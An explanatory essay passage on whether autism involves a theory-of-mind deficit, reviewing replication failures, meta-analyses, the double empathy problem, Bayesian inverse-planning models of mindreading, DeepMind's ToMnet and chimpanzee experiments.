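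The Eyes test has a different weakness. Nobody checked what the people in the photographs were feeling, so the right answer is the word the test's designers chose. Gernsbacher and Yergeau quote the creators of a children's version, who admitted that they didn't know what the children in their photographs had felt. A high score therefore shows that someone reads faces the way most other people do, which may not be accurate.

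Gernsbacher and Yergeau compare this series of tests to an arms race, in which researchers respond to each pass with a new test. Using harder tests is reasonable, because a task that a typical five-year-old can do will not reveal a mild difficulty in an adult, but those tests can only support the weak claim. An adult who can say what John thinks Mary believes has a theory of mind by the standard psychologists apply to everyone else, so the strong claim is false. If the same adult then struggles to explain a double bluff, the result might show that their theory of mind is less skilled, but it can't show that they don't have one.

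### Do the early results hold up?

Psychologists compare results from different tests by calculating an *effect size*. One version, *d*, is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals within a group differ. An effect size of −1 here means that the autistic average was one standard deviation below the other group's.

In the 1986 picture-story experiment, autistic children could arrange pictures of ordinary social events, but not those that made sense only in terms of what a character expected. The effect size was −1.714, which is very large. Gernsbacher and Yergeau found four other teams that had repeated the experiment with the same pictures, and none got a significant difference. The pooled effect size of those four replications was −0.039, which is close to zero.

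In the original study, typically developing children got fewer than half of the mechanical stories right, such as one in which a boy kicks a rock down a hill, although Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith had considered these the simplest. They were nearly perfect on the supposedly harder stories about expectations. Gernsbacher and Yergeau know of no later study with this pattern. The experiment was Leslie and Frith's best evidence that autistic children had difficulty with mental states and not with emotion or social life in general, so that argument is now much weaker.

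Several teams have also failed to find a significant difference on first-order and second-order false-belief tasks. For the Strange Stories, the pooled effect size was −1.696 in the early studies and −0.229 in more than a dozen replications. Gernsbacher and Yergeau count this as another failure because the second figure's confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −0.479 to 0.021, which includes zero.

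However, they used a 99.9% interval, which is much wider than the 95% interval psychologists normally report. A 95% interval from the same figures would run from about −0.38 to −0.08, which excludes zero. By the usual standard, the replications show that autistic people do have slightly more difficulty with the Strange Stories, so the difference may be real even though the early studies exaggerated it roughly sevenfold.

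Small samples would help explain the exaggeration. Many of Baron-Cohen's early studies had between 10 and 21 autistic participants, and in groups that small only a very large difference is likely to reach statistical significance. If journals mostly publish significant results, the published differences will be too big on average. Small replications that find no difference could also easily have missed a modest one.

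In the first part of *Is there really no Theory of Mind deficit in autism?*, a five-part blog reply to Gernsbacher and Yergeau on FacilitatedCommunication.org, the blogger accepts that all four repetitions of the picture-story experiment failed. The blogger also points out that the autistic participants in one of them were significantly worse at perceiving emotions. This is some support for a social difficulty, but it does not restore the original finding, which was supposed to show a problem with beliefs, not emotions.

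### How much of it is language?

Most of these tests require a participant to follow a story and answer questions about it in words. Gernsbacher and Yergeau cite studies in which comprehension of spoken language predicted nearly half of the variation in false-belief scores, and others in which vocabulary or grammar predicted nearly three quarters. In studies that compared autistic and non-autistic people, vocabulary was a better predictor of the scores than autism was. Children with specific language impairment also tend to fail, as do many children who are deaf or blind, or who have cerebral palsy or epilepsy. This counts against the idea that failure is distinctive of autism. Baron-Cohen defended that idea for almost two decades before conceding that failure "may not be specific" to autism.

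Language can't easily explain the 1985 result, though. The children with Down's syndrome had much lower verbal mental ages than the autistic children, yet most of them passed. Language also can't easily explain why autistic children passed the photograph task and failed the false-belief task, since the two use similar stories and questions. "Where will Sally look?" may be harder to interpret than a question about a photograph, or verbal mental age may be a poor measure of grammar. Both suggestions are reasonable, but a defender of the language explanation would need to show that they account for a difference as large as the one in 1985.

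The causal direction is also uncertain. A child who pays less attention to what other people are thinking may learn fewer words from them. Adjusting for vocabulary could then remove part of the difficulty researchers want to measure, but without the adjustment they may be measuring vocabulary.

### Do the tests measure one ability?

If the Strange Stories and the Eyes test both measured theory of mind, people who did well on one would usually do well on the other. Across 27 samples, Gernsbacher and Yergeau found an average correlation of only 0.089, which means that scores on one test account for less than 1% of the variation in scores on the other. Gernsbacher and Yergeau also cite studies in which the Eyes test did not significantly correlate with the faux pas, Animated Triangles or false-belief tasks, and a few in which false-belief tasks did not correlate with each other.

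In the second part of the blog reply, the blogger notes that two of the studies cited on false-belief tasks had no autistic participants. One tested people with learning disabilities and the other people whose abilities had declined with age. The blogger also argues that the tests could be valid measures of separate aspects of theory of mind. That may be right, but if recognising an expression and explaining a double bluff are nearly unrelated abilities, "theory of mind" isn't one thing that a person could lack, and it becomes much harder to trace autism to the failure of a single mechanism.

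Part of the problem has a less damaging explanation. A short test gives noisy scores, and a test that nearly everyone passes gives scores that hardly vary, so two such tests will correlate poorly even if they measure the same ability. Psychologists also disagree about how much correlations should count. According to *Points of contention in measure evaluation*, an abstract from a recent dispute about mindreading tests, the two sides had different ideas of validity. Roughly, one side asks whether scores relate to each other as a theory predicts, and the other asks whether the questions require the ability at all. The same disagreement has since extended to AI systems' scores on these tests.

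Gernsbacher and Yergeau's most serious criticism is that the tests don't predict how people get on in everyday life. They list dozens of samples in which scores had no significant relationship with autistic traits, empathy, social skills or friendships. A list of null results is weaker evidence than a pooled average, because it doesn't show how many studies did find a relationship. The blogger also argues, in the fourth part of the blog reply, that there was no reason to expect some of these relationships. Someone can be good at working out what Sally believes without being especially moved when Sally is upset.

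Both sides have used a study of 395 autistic adults by Michael Lombardo, Baron-Cohen and others, which grouped the adults by how well they did on the Eyes test. The groups differed in language ability but not in autistic traits, self-reported empathy or severity of autism. Gernsbacher and Yergeau take this as evidence that the test doesn't measure anything central to autism. The blogger stresses that only one of the groups had difficulty with the test, so studies that mix the two could easily miss relationships that exist in one of them. This argument defends the test but weakens the claim that mindblindness is universal among autistic people, since it means that a large group of autistic adults had no difficulty with the test.

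### The charge of pseudoscience

In January 2026, the journal *Psychological Inquiry* published the final version of *Autism and the Pseudoscience of Mind* (LaCroix, 2026) alongside eight commentaries. LaCroix argued that the strong claim fails to explain autism and that flawed tests undermine the weak one. He concluded that researchers who still pursue the idea are practicing pseudoscience.

The argument draws on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who thought scientists are often right to keep a theory when the evidence goes against it. When Mercury's orbit didn't fit Newton's laws, astronomers kept the laws and proposed that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit. Lakatos distinguished a research programme's *hard core*, here Newton's laws, from the *auxiliary hypotheses* that connect the core to observations and that scientists may revise. A programme is *progressive* if the revisions lead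 to new predictions that scientists can test, and *degenerating* if they only protect the theory from contrary evidence.

LaCroix thinks the study of theory of mind in autism is degenerating. When autistic people passed a test, researchers said the test was too easy or the participants had passed it without using theory of mind. When critics objected that autism appears long before children pass false-belief tasks, Baron-Cohen extended the theory to include eye gaze and shared attention. LaCroix thinks this risks making the theory trivially true, because differences in shared attention are among the earliest signs people use to recognise autism.

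His 2023 draft poses a dilemma. If the tests are good measures of theory of mind, the many autistic people who pass them already refute the claim that autistic people lack one. If the tests are poor measures, passing doesn't count against the claim, but failing doesn't support it either, and nothing is left that could refute it.

The dilemma is effective against the strong claim but less so against the weak one, because an imperfect test can still carry some information. Bathroom scales that are often wrong by a kilogram are a poor way to monitor one person's diet, but they will still show that one large group of people is heavier than another. An error that affects one group more than the other would ruin the comparison, and a test that depends heavily on language might introduce one. The weak claim is also easy to refute in principle, by comparing large groups with similar language ability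 on a well-designed test and finding no difference.

LaCroix also suggests that autistic children may have had good reasons for their answers in 1985. The experimenters' writings often refer to "naughty Anne", so a child might suppose that Sally knows about Anne's tricks and will check the box. The second trial makes this unlikely because the autistic children who failed it pointed to the experimenter's pocket, not the box, where a suspicious Sally would have looked. Another suggestion, which LaCroix takes from a discussion among autistic people, is that children may think adults simply know things. That would explain why they pointed to the pocket, but the other two groups saw the same dolls and most of them chose the basket.

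The programme may have made a risky prediction in the 18-month screening study, since most of the toddlers it picked out for lacking joint attention and pretend play turned out to be autistic. LaCroix could answer that someone who had never heard of theory of mind might have predicted the same result from the early signs of autism. His description of the programme as degenerating fits the history of the universal claim well. "Pseudoscience" is harsher, and hard to apply to a field in which researchers kept publishing results that went against their claims.

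In their commentary, *Why Does the Theory-of-Mind Paradigm of Autism Persist?*, Malinowska, Petrolini and Serpico (2026) sided with LaCroix and gave three reasons why counterevidence has made so little difference. The evidence often fits more than one theory, the way researchers are connected helps established ideas survive, and a field benefits when everybody uses the same tests.

### What an average difference means

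Baron-Cohen, Radecki and colleagues (2026) defend the weak claim in *Do autistic people have degrees of disability in 'theory of mind'?*. The commentary has sixteen authors, including Leslie and Frith, who ran the 1985 experiment with Baron-Cohen. Their single point is that LaCroix ignored a "staggering number of meta-analyses", studies that pool the results of earlier ones. They conclude from forty years of research that autistic people have, on average, "degrees of disability" in theory of mind compared with the general population. "On average" is a weaker claim than "universal", the word Baron-Cohen had often used before.

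In 2019 Tjasa Velikonja, Anne-Kathrin Fett and Eva Velthorst pooled 39 studies of theory of mind in adults and found a difference of −1.09 in Hedges' *g*, which is *d* with a small correction for sample size. Anything beyond 0.8 conventionally counts as large. The figure is almost five times the one from the Strange Stories replications, though the two aren't directly comparable because the meta-analysis covers many tests and includes original studies as well as replications. Inflated results in individual studies can also inflate a pooled estimate. *Are Executive Dysfunctions Relevant for the Autism-Specific Cognitive Profile?*, a 2022 meta-analysis that included theory-of-mind tests, found several effects so far above 1 that the researchers suspected reporting errors and contacted the original authors to check.

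The table below expresses three effect sizes as statements about people, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Effect size | Autistic people who score above the non-autistic average | Chance that a random autistic person outscores a random non-autistic person |
|---|---|---|
| −1.70 (early Strange Stories studies) | 4–5% | 12% |
| −1.09 (2019 meta-analysis of adults) | 14% | 22% |
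| −0.23 (Strange Stories replications) | 41% | 44% |

Even if the 2019 figure is right, about one autistic adult in seven does better on these tests than the average non-autistic adult. If the replications are more accurate, knowing that someone is autistic barely helps predict their score. A low score is equally poor evidence that someone is autistic, because so many other people get low scores.

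The difficulty may also not follow a bell curve. Lombardo's results suggest that the average could combine one group with a marked difficulty and another with none, in which case few people would have the average difficulty. In *Theory of Mind Profiles in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Rosello, Berenguer and colleagues (2020) called the evidence for a deficit "extensive and robust", but they sorted autistic children into profiles because they thought researchers had paid too little attention to variation among them.

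The evidence therefore supports the weak claim well as a claim about test scores, but less well as a claim about theory of mind. More meta-analyses of the same tests won't help much, because if a test partly measures vocabulary, pooling forty studies that used it will give a precise estimate of a difference that is partly in vocabulary. The photograph task is more useful here than any of the pooled figures because it was designed to separate reasoning about beliefs from the other demands of the story.

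An average difference also does not show that theory of mind is what makes someone autistic. Tager-Flusberg, who later signed the 2026 commentary, concluded in *Evaluating the Theory-of-Mind Hypothesis of Autism* (2007) that autism involves delays as well as deficits, and that these are not confined to theory of mind. LaCroix's draft makes the related point that difficulty with other people's beliefs would not explain repetitive movements, intense interests or sensitivity to sound and touch, which are also part of the diagnosis.

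### What Baron-Cohen holds now

In July 2026 Baron-Cohen publicly distanced himself from his phrase "extreme male brain", though not from "mindblindness". He had used the phrase for his theory from the early 2000s that autism is an extreme form of a typically male profile, with a strong drive to *systemise* and less empathy. In an interview with Gal (2025), in *Invisible Disability and Hidden Potential*, he described systemising as analysing rules and causes to find predictable patterns. He now thinks the phrase was a mistake, and told The Spectator, in *Why the 'extreme male brain' theory of autism has been disowned* (2026), that it was "too broad to be useful" and open to misunderstanding. The University of Cambridge (2026) reported that he still supports the scientific concepts behind it.

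He also told the Guardian that it is a myth that autistic people lack empathy. This is compatible with the commentary he co-wrote for *Psychological Inquiry* if empathy means caring about how others feel and theory of mind means working out what they think and feel. Someone can be slow to notice that a friend is upset but very concerned once they know. Judging by these statements, Baron-Cohen now holds that autistic people care about others but have more difficulty reading them on average, and he has not withdrawn the idea of mindblindness as a matter of degree.

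Some autistic critics think this is too little. Farahar (2026), in *Regret Is Not Retraction*, objects that Baron-Cohen gave up a phrase but kept the theory, and that the myth he now rejects grew out of his own work on theory of mind. Farahar writes that the supposed autistic empathy deficit disappears in studies that take into account *alexithymia*, a difficulty in identifying and describing one's own emotions that many autistic people have and many don't. Those studies concern feeling and recognising emotions, so they count against the empathy myth more than against the claim about beliefs.

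*Autistic people are not mind blind* (LaCroix, 2026) describes a practical harm. Teachers and doctors who expect autistic people to lack insight into minds are less likely to trust what autistic people say about their own lives. Researchers have distrusted such accounts too. LaCroix's draft quotes Frith and Happé's comment on an autistic person's account of his inner experience: "Very little of this description seemed believable."

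### Misunderstanding in both directions

In 2012 the sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, proposed that social difficulties between autistic and non-autistic people are mutual. He called this the *double empathy problem*. Two people who experience the world and express themselves differently will have trouble understanding each other, but because most people are not autistic, people tend to attribute it to the autistic person.

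There is good evidence that non-autistic people also have trouble understanding autistic people. Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, review studies in which non-autistic people struggled to identify autistic people's facial expressions and mental states, overestimated how self-centred autistic people were, and formed negative impressions of them within moments. In another study, non-autistic people said they had been helpful to autistic people, but observers saw no sign of it.

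If the problem is a mismatch, as Milton proposed, two autistic people should communicate well with each other, which the deficit account does not predict. In 2020 Catherine Crompton and her colleagues tested this with a version of the game Telephone. A researcher told a story to one person, who retold it to a second, and so on through a chain of eight. Some chains were entirely autistic, some entirely non-autistic, and some alternated between the two. The autistic chains preserved as much of the story as the non-autistic ones, while the mixed chains lost significantly more. People also reported better rapport with partners from their own group.

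The result became influential, but it came from only 72 people in nine chains, three of each type. The statistical analysis treated the participants as independent, even though nobody in a chain can pass on a detail that the previous person left out. One forgetful storyteller near the start of a mixed chain could have lowered the scores of everyone after them.

In the much larger 2025 study, Crompton and colleagues tested 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in chains of up to six. They published their predictions in advance, and their analysis allowed for the dependence within each chain. Participants passed a fictional story and a factual passage along each chain, and about a third of them were not told who was autistic.

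This time the mixed chains did no worse than the others. The data favoured a model that ignored the type of chain, by a factor of about eight for the story and 125 for the factual passage. Autistic chains again performed about as well as non-autistic ones overall. They lost details of the story slightly faster, but Crompton and colleagues had not predicted this difference, and it only just reached significance. Rapport did not follow the predicted pattern either. People retelling the passages reported the best rapport in non-autistic chains, and autistic chains had no clear advantage over mixed ones. Listeners reported better rapport if they knew whether their partner was autistic.

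Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, found no breakdown in mixed chains when people showed one another how to fold a puzzle toy into the shape of a dog. The ages and genders of the 310 participants match those in the other 2025 study almost exactly, so most or all of them were probably the same people, and the finding isn't an independent confirmation.

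Crompton and colleagues suggest that the more varied sample might have hidden an effect of mismatch, since people also differed in age, gender and ethnicity. The 2020 effect may also have been a chance result from a few chains. Either way, the larger experiment is evidence against the idea that autistic and non-autistic people communicate less effectively with each other than within their own groups. It is also evidence against the idea that autistic people are poor communicators in general, at least among verbal adults with above-average IQs, who made up most of this sample.

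The experiment bears less directly on mindblindness, because retelling a story well takes memory and clear speech but doesn't necessarily require working out what the listener believes. The double empathy problem can explain why an autistic man misreads a non-autistic colleague's smile, but it doesn't as easily explain why an autistic child with good verbal ability fails the Sally-Anne test, since Sally's mistake comes from what she didn't see, not from how she expresses herself.

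### Placing a mind before reading it

In 2025 Emily Long, Caroline Catmur and Geoffrey Bird reviewed the existing accounts of theory of mind in autism and concluded that none was adequate. According to CRAE's summary, *The theory of mind hypothesis of autism*, they argued that it is an oversimplification to say autistic people lack a theory of mind, and that the evidence contradicts this claim. They proposed approaching the question through a framework called *Mind-space*.

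It starts from the idea that people have to know what sort of mind they are dealing with before they can tell what is in it. Suppose a manager replies to a long report with the single word "Fine." One employee thinks she is annoyed. Another, who knows she is always brief, thinks she is satisfied. Both employees have the concept of annoyance and have seen the same message, but they have different ideas of the manager.

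In the framework, each way minds differ, such as how trusting, forgetful or talkative someone is, forms one dimension of a space. A person represents another mind as a location in that space, then uses the location and the situation to infer a belief or feeling. The inference can be wrong because the space lacks a dimension that matters, because the person puts the other mind in the wrong place, or because the person places it correctly but misjudges how such a mind would respond.

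People learn about this space from the minds they meet, including their own. Someone who has known few autistic people may therefore misplace them in it, and an autistic person may have trouble placing people whose reactions are very different from theirs. This is a possible mechanism for the double empathy problem, and it allows that one side may have more difficulty than the other. A child who thinks that adults always know where things are also misplaces Sally's mind in the space, and could give the wrong answer despite understanding what a false belief is.

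The flexibility is also a risk, since a researcher could after the fact describe almost any mistake about another person as a misplacement. To test the framework, researchers need to measure where someone places another mind separately from what they infer the other person is thinking. They also need to know what that person really thought, which they can't learn from a photograph of a stranger's eyes.

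## How beliefs and desires can be inferred from behaviour

Someone who knows what sort of mind they are dealing with still has to work out what it believes and wants. Suppose a man walks past a café on a cold morning. He may not want coffee, he may want it but think the café is closed, or he may be on his way to a café he likes better. All three explanations fit what he did, so watching him does not show which is true. Philosophers and psychologists have long disagreed about how people choose between such explanations. More recently, researchers have turned one answer into a mathematical model and tested it against people's judgments.

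### Theory-theory and simulation

According to the philosopher Gordon, most researchers from the 1960s onwards assumed that people understand each other using general knowledge, much of which they can't put into words. The core principle of this knowledge is that beliefs and desires together cause intentional actions. On this view, called *theory-theory*, an observer predicts what Sally will do by applying generalisations, such as that people look for things where they believe them to be. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, describes the usual version, in which children form hypotheses about minds and check them against experience, much as scientists do.

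In the late 1980s, some philosophers proposed *simulation* as an alternative. They argued that an observer doesn't need a theory of minds because she can experiment with her own. She imagines having Sally's beliefs and desires, makes a decision based on them, and attributes that decision to Sally instead of acting on it. She doesn't need to know how decisions work, just as an engineer can test a model aeroplane in a wind tunnel without being able to solve the equations for the airflow.

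The two accounts predict different mistakes. If people use a theory, they should go wrong where the theory is wrong. An observer whose theory leaves out forgetting will expect everyone to remember where they put their keys, even if she is always losing her own. If people simulate, their mistakes should reflect their own minds. A host who has just eaten will cook too little for hungry guests because his own lack of appetite affects the simulation. A cautious person will expect a gambler to stop sooner than the gambler actually does.

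Simulation should also succeed in some cases where a theory would fail. If nearly everyone shares an odd bias, a person who simulates will predict it in others without having noticed it, but a person who uses a theory will miss it unless the theory includes it.

A three-year-old's mistake about Sally is consistent with both accounts. The child may not yet know that beliefs can be false, or she may know this but let her own knowledge of where the marble is affect her simulation of Sally. People may also use both methods. Cuzzolin suggests that a machine should first use its own reasoning to simulate an unfamiliar agent, then revise its expectations with experience.

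Cuzzolin also objects that theory-theory would require people to store a wastefully large number of theories about others. That would be a problem if each acquaintance needed a separate theory, but a single principle about how people choose, like the one the mathematical model is built on, could cover many people and situations.

### Working backwards from an action

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, began with the way a sensible person plans. Given what she wants and what she believes, she tends to choose the action that will get it with the least effort. An observer who knows this can reason in reverse, from the action to the beliefs and desires that would have made it a good choice. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum first applied the idea to goals alone, and then to beliefs and desires together in *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2011). In its simplest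 form, the model is:

P(belief, desire | action, situation) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief | situation) × P(desire)

P stands for probability, the vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side is what the observer wants to know: how probable a particular combination of belief and desire is, now that she has seen the action. To find it, she multiplies three quantities:

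- **P(action | belief, desire)** is the chance that someone with that belief and desire would act this way.
- **P(belief | situation)** is the chance that someone in that situation would have the belief, which depends mainly on what they could see.
- **P(desire)** is how common the desire is.

She does this for every combination she considers, then divides each result by the total so that the probabilities add up to one. This is Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities given evidence.

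The model represents the belief separately from the real situation, so it can include a belief that the observer knows to be false. Leslie's decoupling serves the same purpose. The formula also treats beliefs and desires as independent, which isn't true of wishful thinkers.

The model calculates the chance of an action from the action's expected value to the agent, which is how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are, minus the effort involved. The probability of each action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of β times its expected value. A higher β means the agent more reliably picks the action with the highest expected value. If β is zero, the agent chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always picks that action.

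This formula is compatible with both theory-theory and simulation. An observer could get P(action | belief, desire) from general knowledge about how people choose, or by working out what she would choose herself. Baker and colleagues suggested in 2009 that people interpret others with the same kind of mental processes they use to plan their own actions, which is close to simulation.

### Sally's search in numbers

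Suppose an observer sees Anne move the marble from the basket to the box and knows that Sally wants it. He is 90% sure that Sally missed the move, and gives a 10% chance that she saw it through the window. He also assumes that Sally doesn't always look where she believes the marble is. In the first of the 2009 experiments, a β of 2 matched people's judgments best. If looking in the right place is worth one unit more to Sally than looking in the wrong one, a β of 2 means that she looks where she believes the marble is with probability *e*² / (*e*² + 1), or 0.88. The unit is arbitrary, so 0.88 is only illustrative.

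| What Sally believes | Before she acts | And she looks in the basket | And she looks in the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The marble is in the basket (false) | 0.90 | 0.90 × 0.88 = 0.792 | 0.90 × 0.12 = 0.108 |
| The marble is in the box (true) | 0.10 | 0.10 × 0.12 = 0.012 | 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.088 |
| Total | 1.00 | 0.804 | 0.196 |

The observer therefore puts the probability that Sally will look in the basket at about 0.80. An observer who assumes that Sally shares his own belief that the marble is in the box puts it at only 0.12. Children who fail the false-belief task make the same mistake.

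Now suppose that Sally goes to the box. The probability that she had the false belief falls from 0.90 to 0.108 / 0.196, or about 0.55, so it is still slightly more likely than not that she believed the marble was in the basket and went to the box by mistake. This result depends heavily on how reliably the observer thinks Sally acts on her beliefs. With a β of 5, she would look where she believes the marble is more than 99% of the time, and the same trip to the box would reduce the probability of a false belief to about 0.06. Two people who watch the same action and agree about what Sally could see can therefore reach opposite conclusions about what she believed.

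Her desires matter too. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 20% chance that she wants a toy that Anne keeps in the box, and not the marble. If she goes to the box, the probability that she wanted the toy rises to about 0.53. The probability that she had a false belief about the marble now falls only to about 0.74, because wanting the toy would explain her action just as well as knowing about the move. So an observer often has to consider a belief and a desire together, rather than working out the belief first.

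### Comparing the model with people

In the 2009 experiments, people watched a dot move through a simple maze with three possible goals, marked A, B and C. The experimenters described the dots as intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, sixteen people rated how likely each goal was at various points along the dot's path.

In some mazes, the dot went around the end of a solid wall, and people thought A and B were about equally likely to be its goal. In others, the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the dot still went around the wall, people thought B was much less likely. The dot moved the same way in both cases, so people's judgments depended on a route it had not taken. The model makes the same inference, because going around is a poor way to reach B when there is a gap.

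Baker and colleagues measured how well the model's predictions matched people's ratings using a correlation, which is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in line and 0 if they are unrelated. The best version of the model, in which goals occasionally change, scored 0.97, but a simple rule that the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards scored 0.96. The model and the rule agree on most paths and differ mainly when the latest step could lead to either of two goals. In those cases people took the earlier path into account, as the model does.

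A later experiment distinguished them more clearly. Twenty-three people saw a dot reach the same goal several times, sometimes with a detour through the same spot, and predicted its route from a new starting point. A version of the model in which agents can have subgoals scored 0.96. The simple rule scored only 0.54, as did the version with changing goals, which had done best in the earlier experiments. The results are good evidence that people infer goals from actions by assuming that others plan efficiently, but no single version of the model accounted for all of them.

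None of these experiments involved false beliefs, because the model assumed that the dot could see the whole maze. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) removed that assumption in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks visit the campus, but there are only two parking spaces. The student can see the Korean truck in the nearer space. He walks past it and around a building, sees the Lebanese truck in the other space, and goes back to the Korean one.

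People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and thought that the Mexican truck was probably behind the building, even though no Mexican truck appears in the scene. The model makes the same inference, because walking past the Korean truck was only worth the effort if he hoped for something better, and turning back shows that the Lebanese truck was not what he had hoped for.

Sixteen people rated the student's desires and his original belief in 73 scenarios like this one. In a second experiment, 176 people could not see where three food carts were and had to work it out from the path of someone who could. They knew that he preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. On one path, he looked at the north position, went west, and returned to the north. People inferred that the Burmese cart was in the north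 and that he had found the Afghan cart closed in the west. If he had found the Colombian cart there, he would have checked the east.

The table compares the full model with three simpler ones. Each score is a correlation with people's average ratings in scenarios that the researchers had not used to adjust that model.

| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
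| The agent always knows the truth | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs no effort | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Cues from movement, no mental states | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that uses only movement cues matched people's ratings of beliefs about as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone are weak evidence that people reason about mental states. Baker and colleagues point out that the cue model's predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside them. Its results in the other columns count more heavily against it. It needed ten adjustable weights for the first experiment and a new set of 48 for the second, and it still did much worse on the hidden carts than the full model, which applied the same principles in both experiments.

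The correlation of 0.91 for desires is also less impressive than it looks. The scenarios fell into seven types, according to which trucks were present and where the student went. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions about desires were essentially unrelated to people's ratings. The researchers also left out five scenarios in which the student's path made no sense for a rational agent. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how people interpret behaviour that seems irrational, which is often when they most need to know what someone is thinking.

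Psychologists have shown many times that people don't always choose rationally. Baker and colleagues suggest that these results are so surprising because people expect others to be more rational than they are. If so, that favours theory-theory over simulation, because an observer who simulated the choice with her own equally biased mind should have predicted the bias. But Baker and colleagues claim only that the model captures what people conclude, and people may reach those conclusions by a different process.

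### A network that learned to predict agents

Baker and colleagues had to specify in advance how agents see, form beliefs and plan. Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, thought that this would become impractical in more complex settings, and built a system that learned to predict agents from examples. Most of them worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Their system, *ToMnet*, was the first well-known learned version of a theory of mind. It has three neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of internal values:

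- The *character network* turns records of an agent's past behaviour into a list of numbers that summarises what the agent is like.
- The *mental-state network* combines that summary with what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and produces another list.
- The *prediction network* uses both lists and the current state of the world to predict the agent's next move and which object it will go for.

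The researchers trained ToMnet's three networks together on many different agents so that it would learn both what agents have in common and how to adapt quickly to a new one. The character network partly resembles the Mind-space framework, since it places an agent among other possible agents before the system predicts what that agent will do.

The agents moved around *gridworlds*, small maps of squares with walls and coloured objects. For the false-belief test, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that could remember what they had seen but could see only the five-by-five block of squares around them. Each agent had to reach a star before collecting its favourite object. The agent saw the object, then moved away to the star. When it reached the star, the objects sometimes swapped places. If the agent was close enough to see the swap, it became much less likely to turn back towards the object's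 old position. If it was too far away to see the swap, it was as likely to turn back as when no swap had happened.

ToMnet's input covered the whole grid, including swaps the agent couldn't see. It still predicted that an agent would go back after an unseen swap, although it overestimated how much distant changes would affect the agent. The results were similar even when its training included no swaps, so it can't simply have memorised how agents behave after one.

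One objection is that ToMnet may have learned only about behaviour. Its training rewarded accurate predictions of what agents would do and didn't require the "mental-state" network to represent mental states. In this world, an agent's next move doesn't depend on changes more than two squares away, and agents return to where they last saw an object. A system that had learned these two rules could pass the test by a *shortcut*, a way to reach the right answer without representing anyone's mental state. This could also explain why ToMnet passed without having seen swaps, since the rules hold whether or not objects move.

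ToMnet had to track what each agent had seen separately from where the objects now were. Someone who thinks a belief is whatever does this job might say that ToMnet represents beliefs. Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version to predict where agents would report the objects to be. But it learned from the agents' own reports, which gave it far more direct access to their beliefs than people have to each other's. The reports also had no influence on what the agents did, so they weren't beliefs in the sense Baker's model uses, where beliefs cause actions.

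### Povinelli's problem

Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, had already made the same objection to experiments on apes. They accepted that chimpanzees form abstract categories of behaviour. A chimpanzee who sees another with bristling hair and pursed lips can recognise a threat and expect a charge. They asked whether chimpanzees also think about the mental states behind the behaviour.

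Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello ran experiments in which a low-ranking chimpanzee competed with a dominant one for hidden food. The low-ranking chimpanzee was more likely to go for the food if the dominant had not seen where it was. It may have reasoned that the dominant didn't know where the food was, or it may have followed a rule of avoiding food that was put down while a dominant was present and facing it. In one control, the experimenters replaced the dominant with another that had not been there when the food was hidden. The rule covers this case too, because it applies only to the dominant that was present at the hiding.

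Povinelli and Vonk argued that more controls of this kind would not help. A chimpanzee must notice that the dominant was facing the food before it can work out that he knows where the food is, and noticing this is already enough to predict what he will do. They also rejected the argument that mindreading is the simpler explanation. A chimpanzee that reasons about minds also needs the categories of behaviour, so the mindreading explanation requires more assumptions.

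Povinelli and Vonk's argument is strong against any single experiment but weaker against a large set of them. Suppose there are five ways to find out that food has moved and four things an animal might do as a result. An observer needs twenty rules to link each source directly to each action, but only nine if she links the sources to a single state, "he knows", and that state to the actions. She can also predict what will happen if there is a sixth source. Povinelli and Vonk accepted that such evidence was possible in principle, but thought that rules about behaviour were enough to explain everything known about chimpanzees. The comparison with movement cues in the 2017 experiments is a limited test of this kind for human adults. It counts against explanations based on simple cues, but not necessarily against those based on the richer categories Povinelli and Vonk had in mind.

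They also proposed an experiment, adapted from a suggestion by the psychologist Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee tries on two buckets and finds that she can see through the blue one but not the red one. Then, for the first time, she sees people wearing the buckets, one in each. If she begs from the person in the blue bucket, she can't be relying on how people in buckets have behaved before. In *Chimpanzee Theory of Mind*, Andrews replied that this experiment is open to the same criticism as the others. The chimpanzee might have learned, for example, that she can still do things with the blue bucket on, and expect the same of people wearing it without thinking about what they see. Andrews would rather test whether chimpanzees look for explanations when someone behaves strangely.

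The later experiment with the see-through barrier follows the same logic as the bucket experiment, because the apes seemed to use their own experience to predict what the actor would do. Simulation would predict this result, but a rule about other individuals' past behaviour can't easily explain it. The result makes a purely behavioural account of apes less plausible, though the reply about the blue bucket is still possible.

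Vonk (2020) reports that opinion has moved towards crediting apes and some other animals with a theory of mind, although some researchers remain sceptical. Povinelli, looking back after twenty years, has become less hopeful that experiments can settle such questions. The answer also matters for theories of human development, because many researchers think theory of mind is a product of language and culture. Krupenye and Call (2019) point out that finding it in another species would show that it can arise without human language and culture.

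### Adding language models to Bayesian inference

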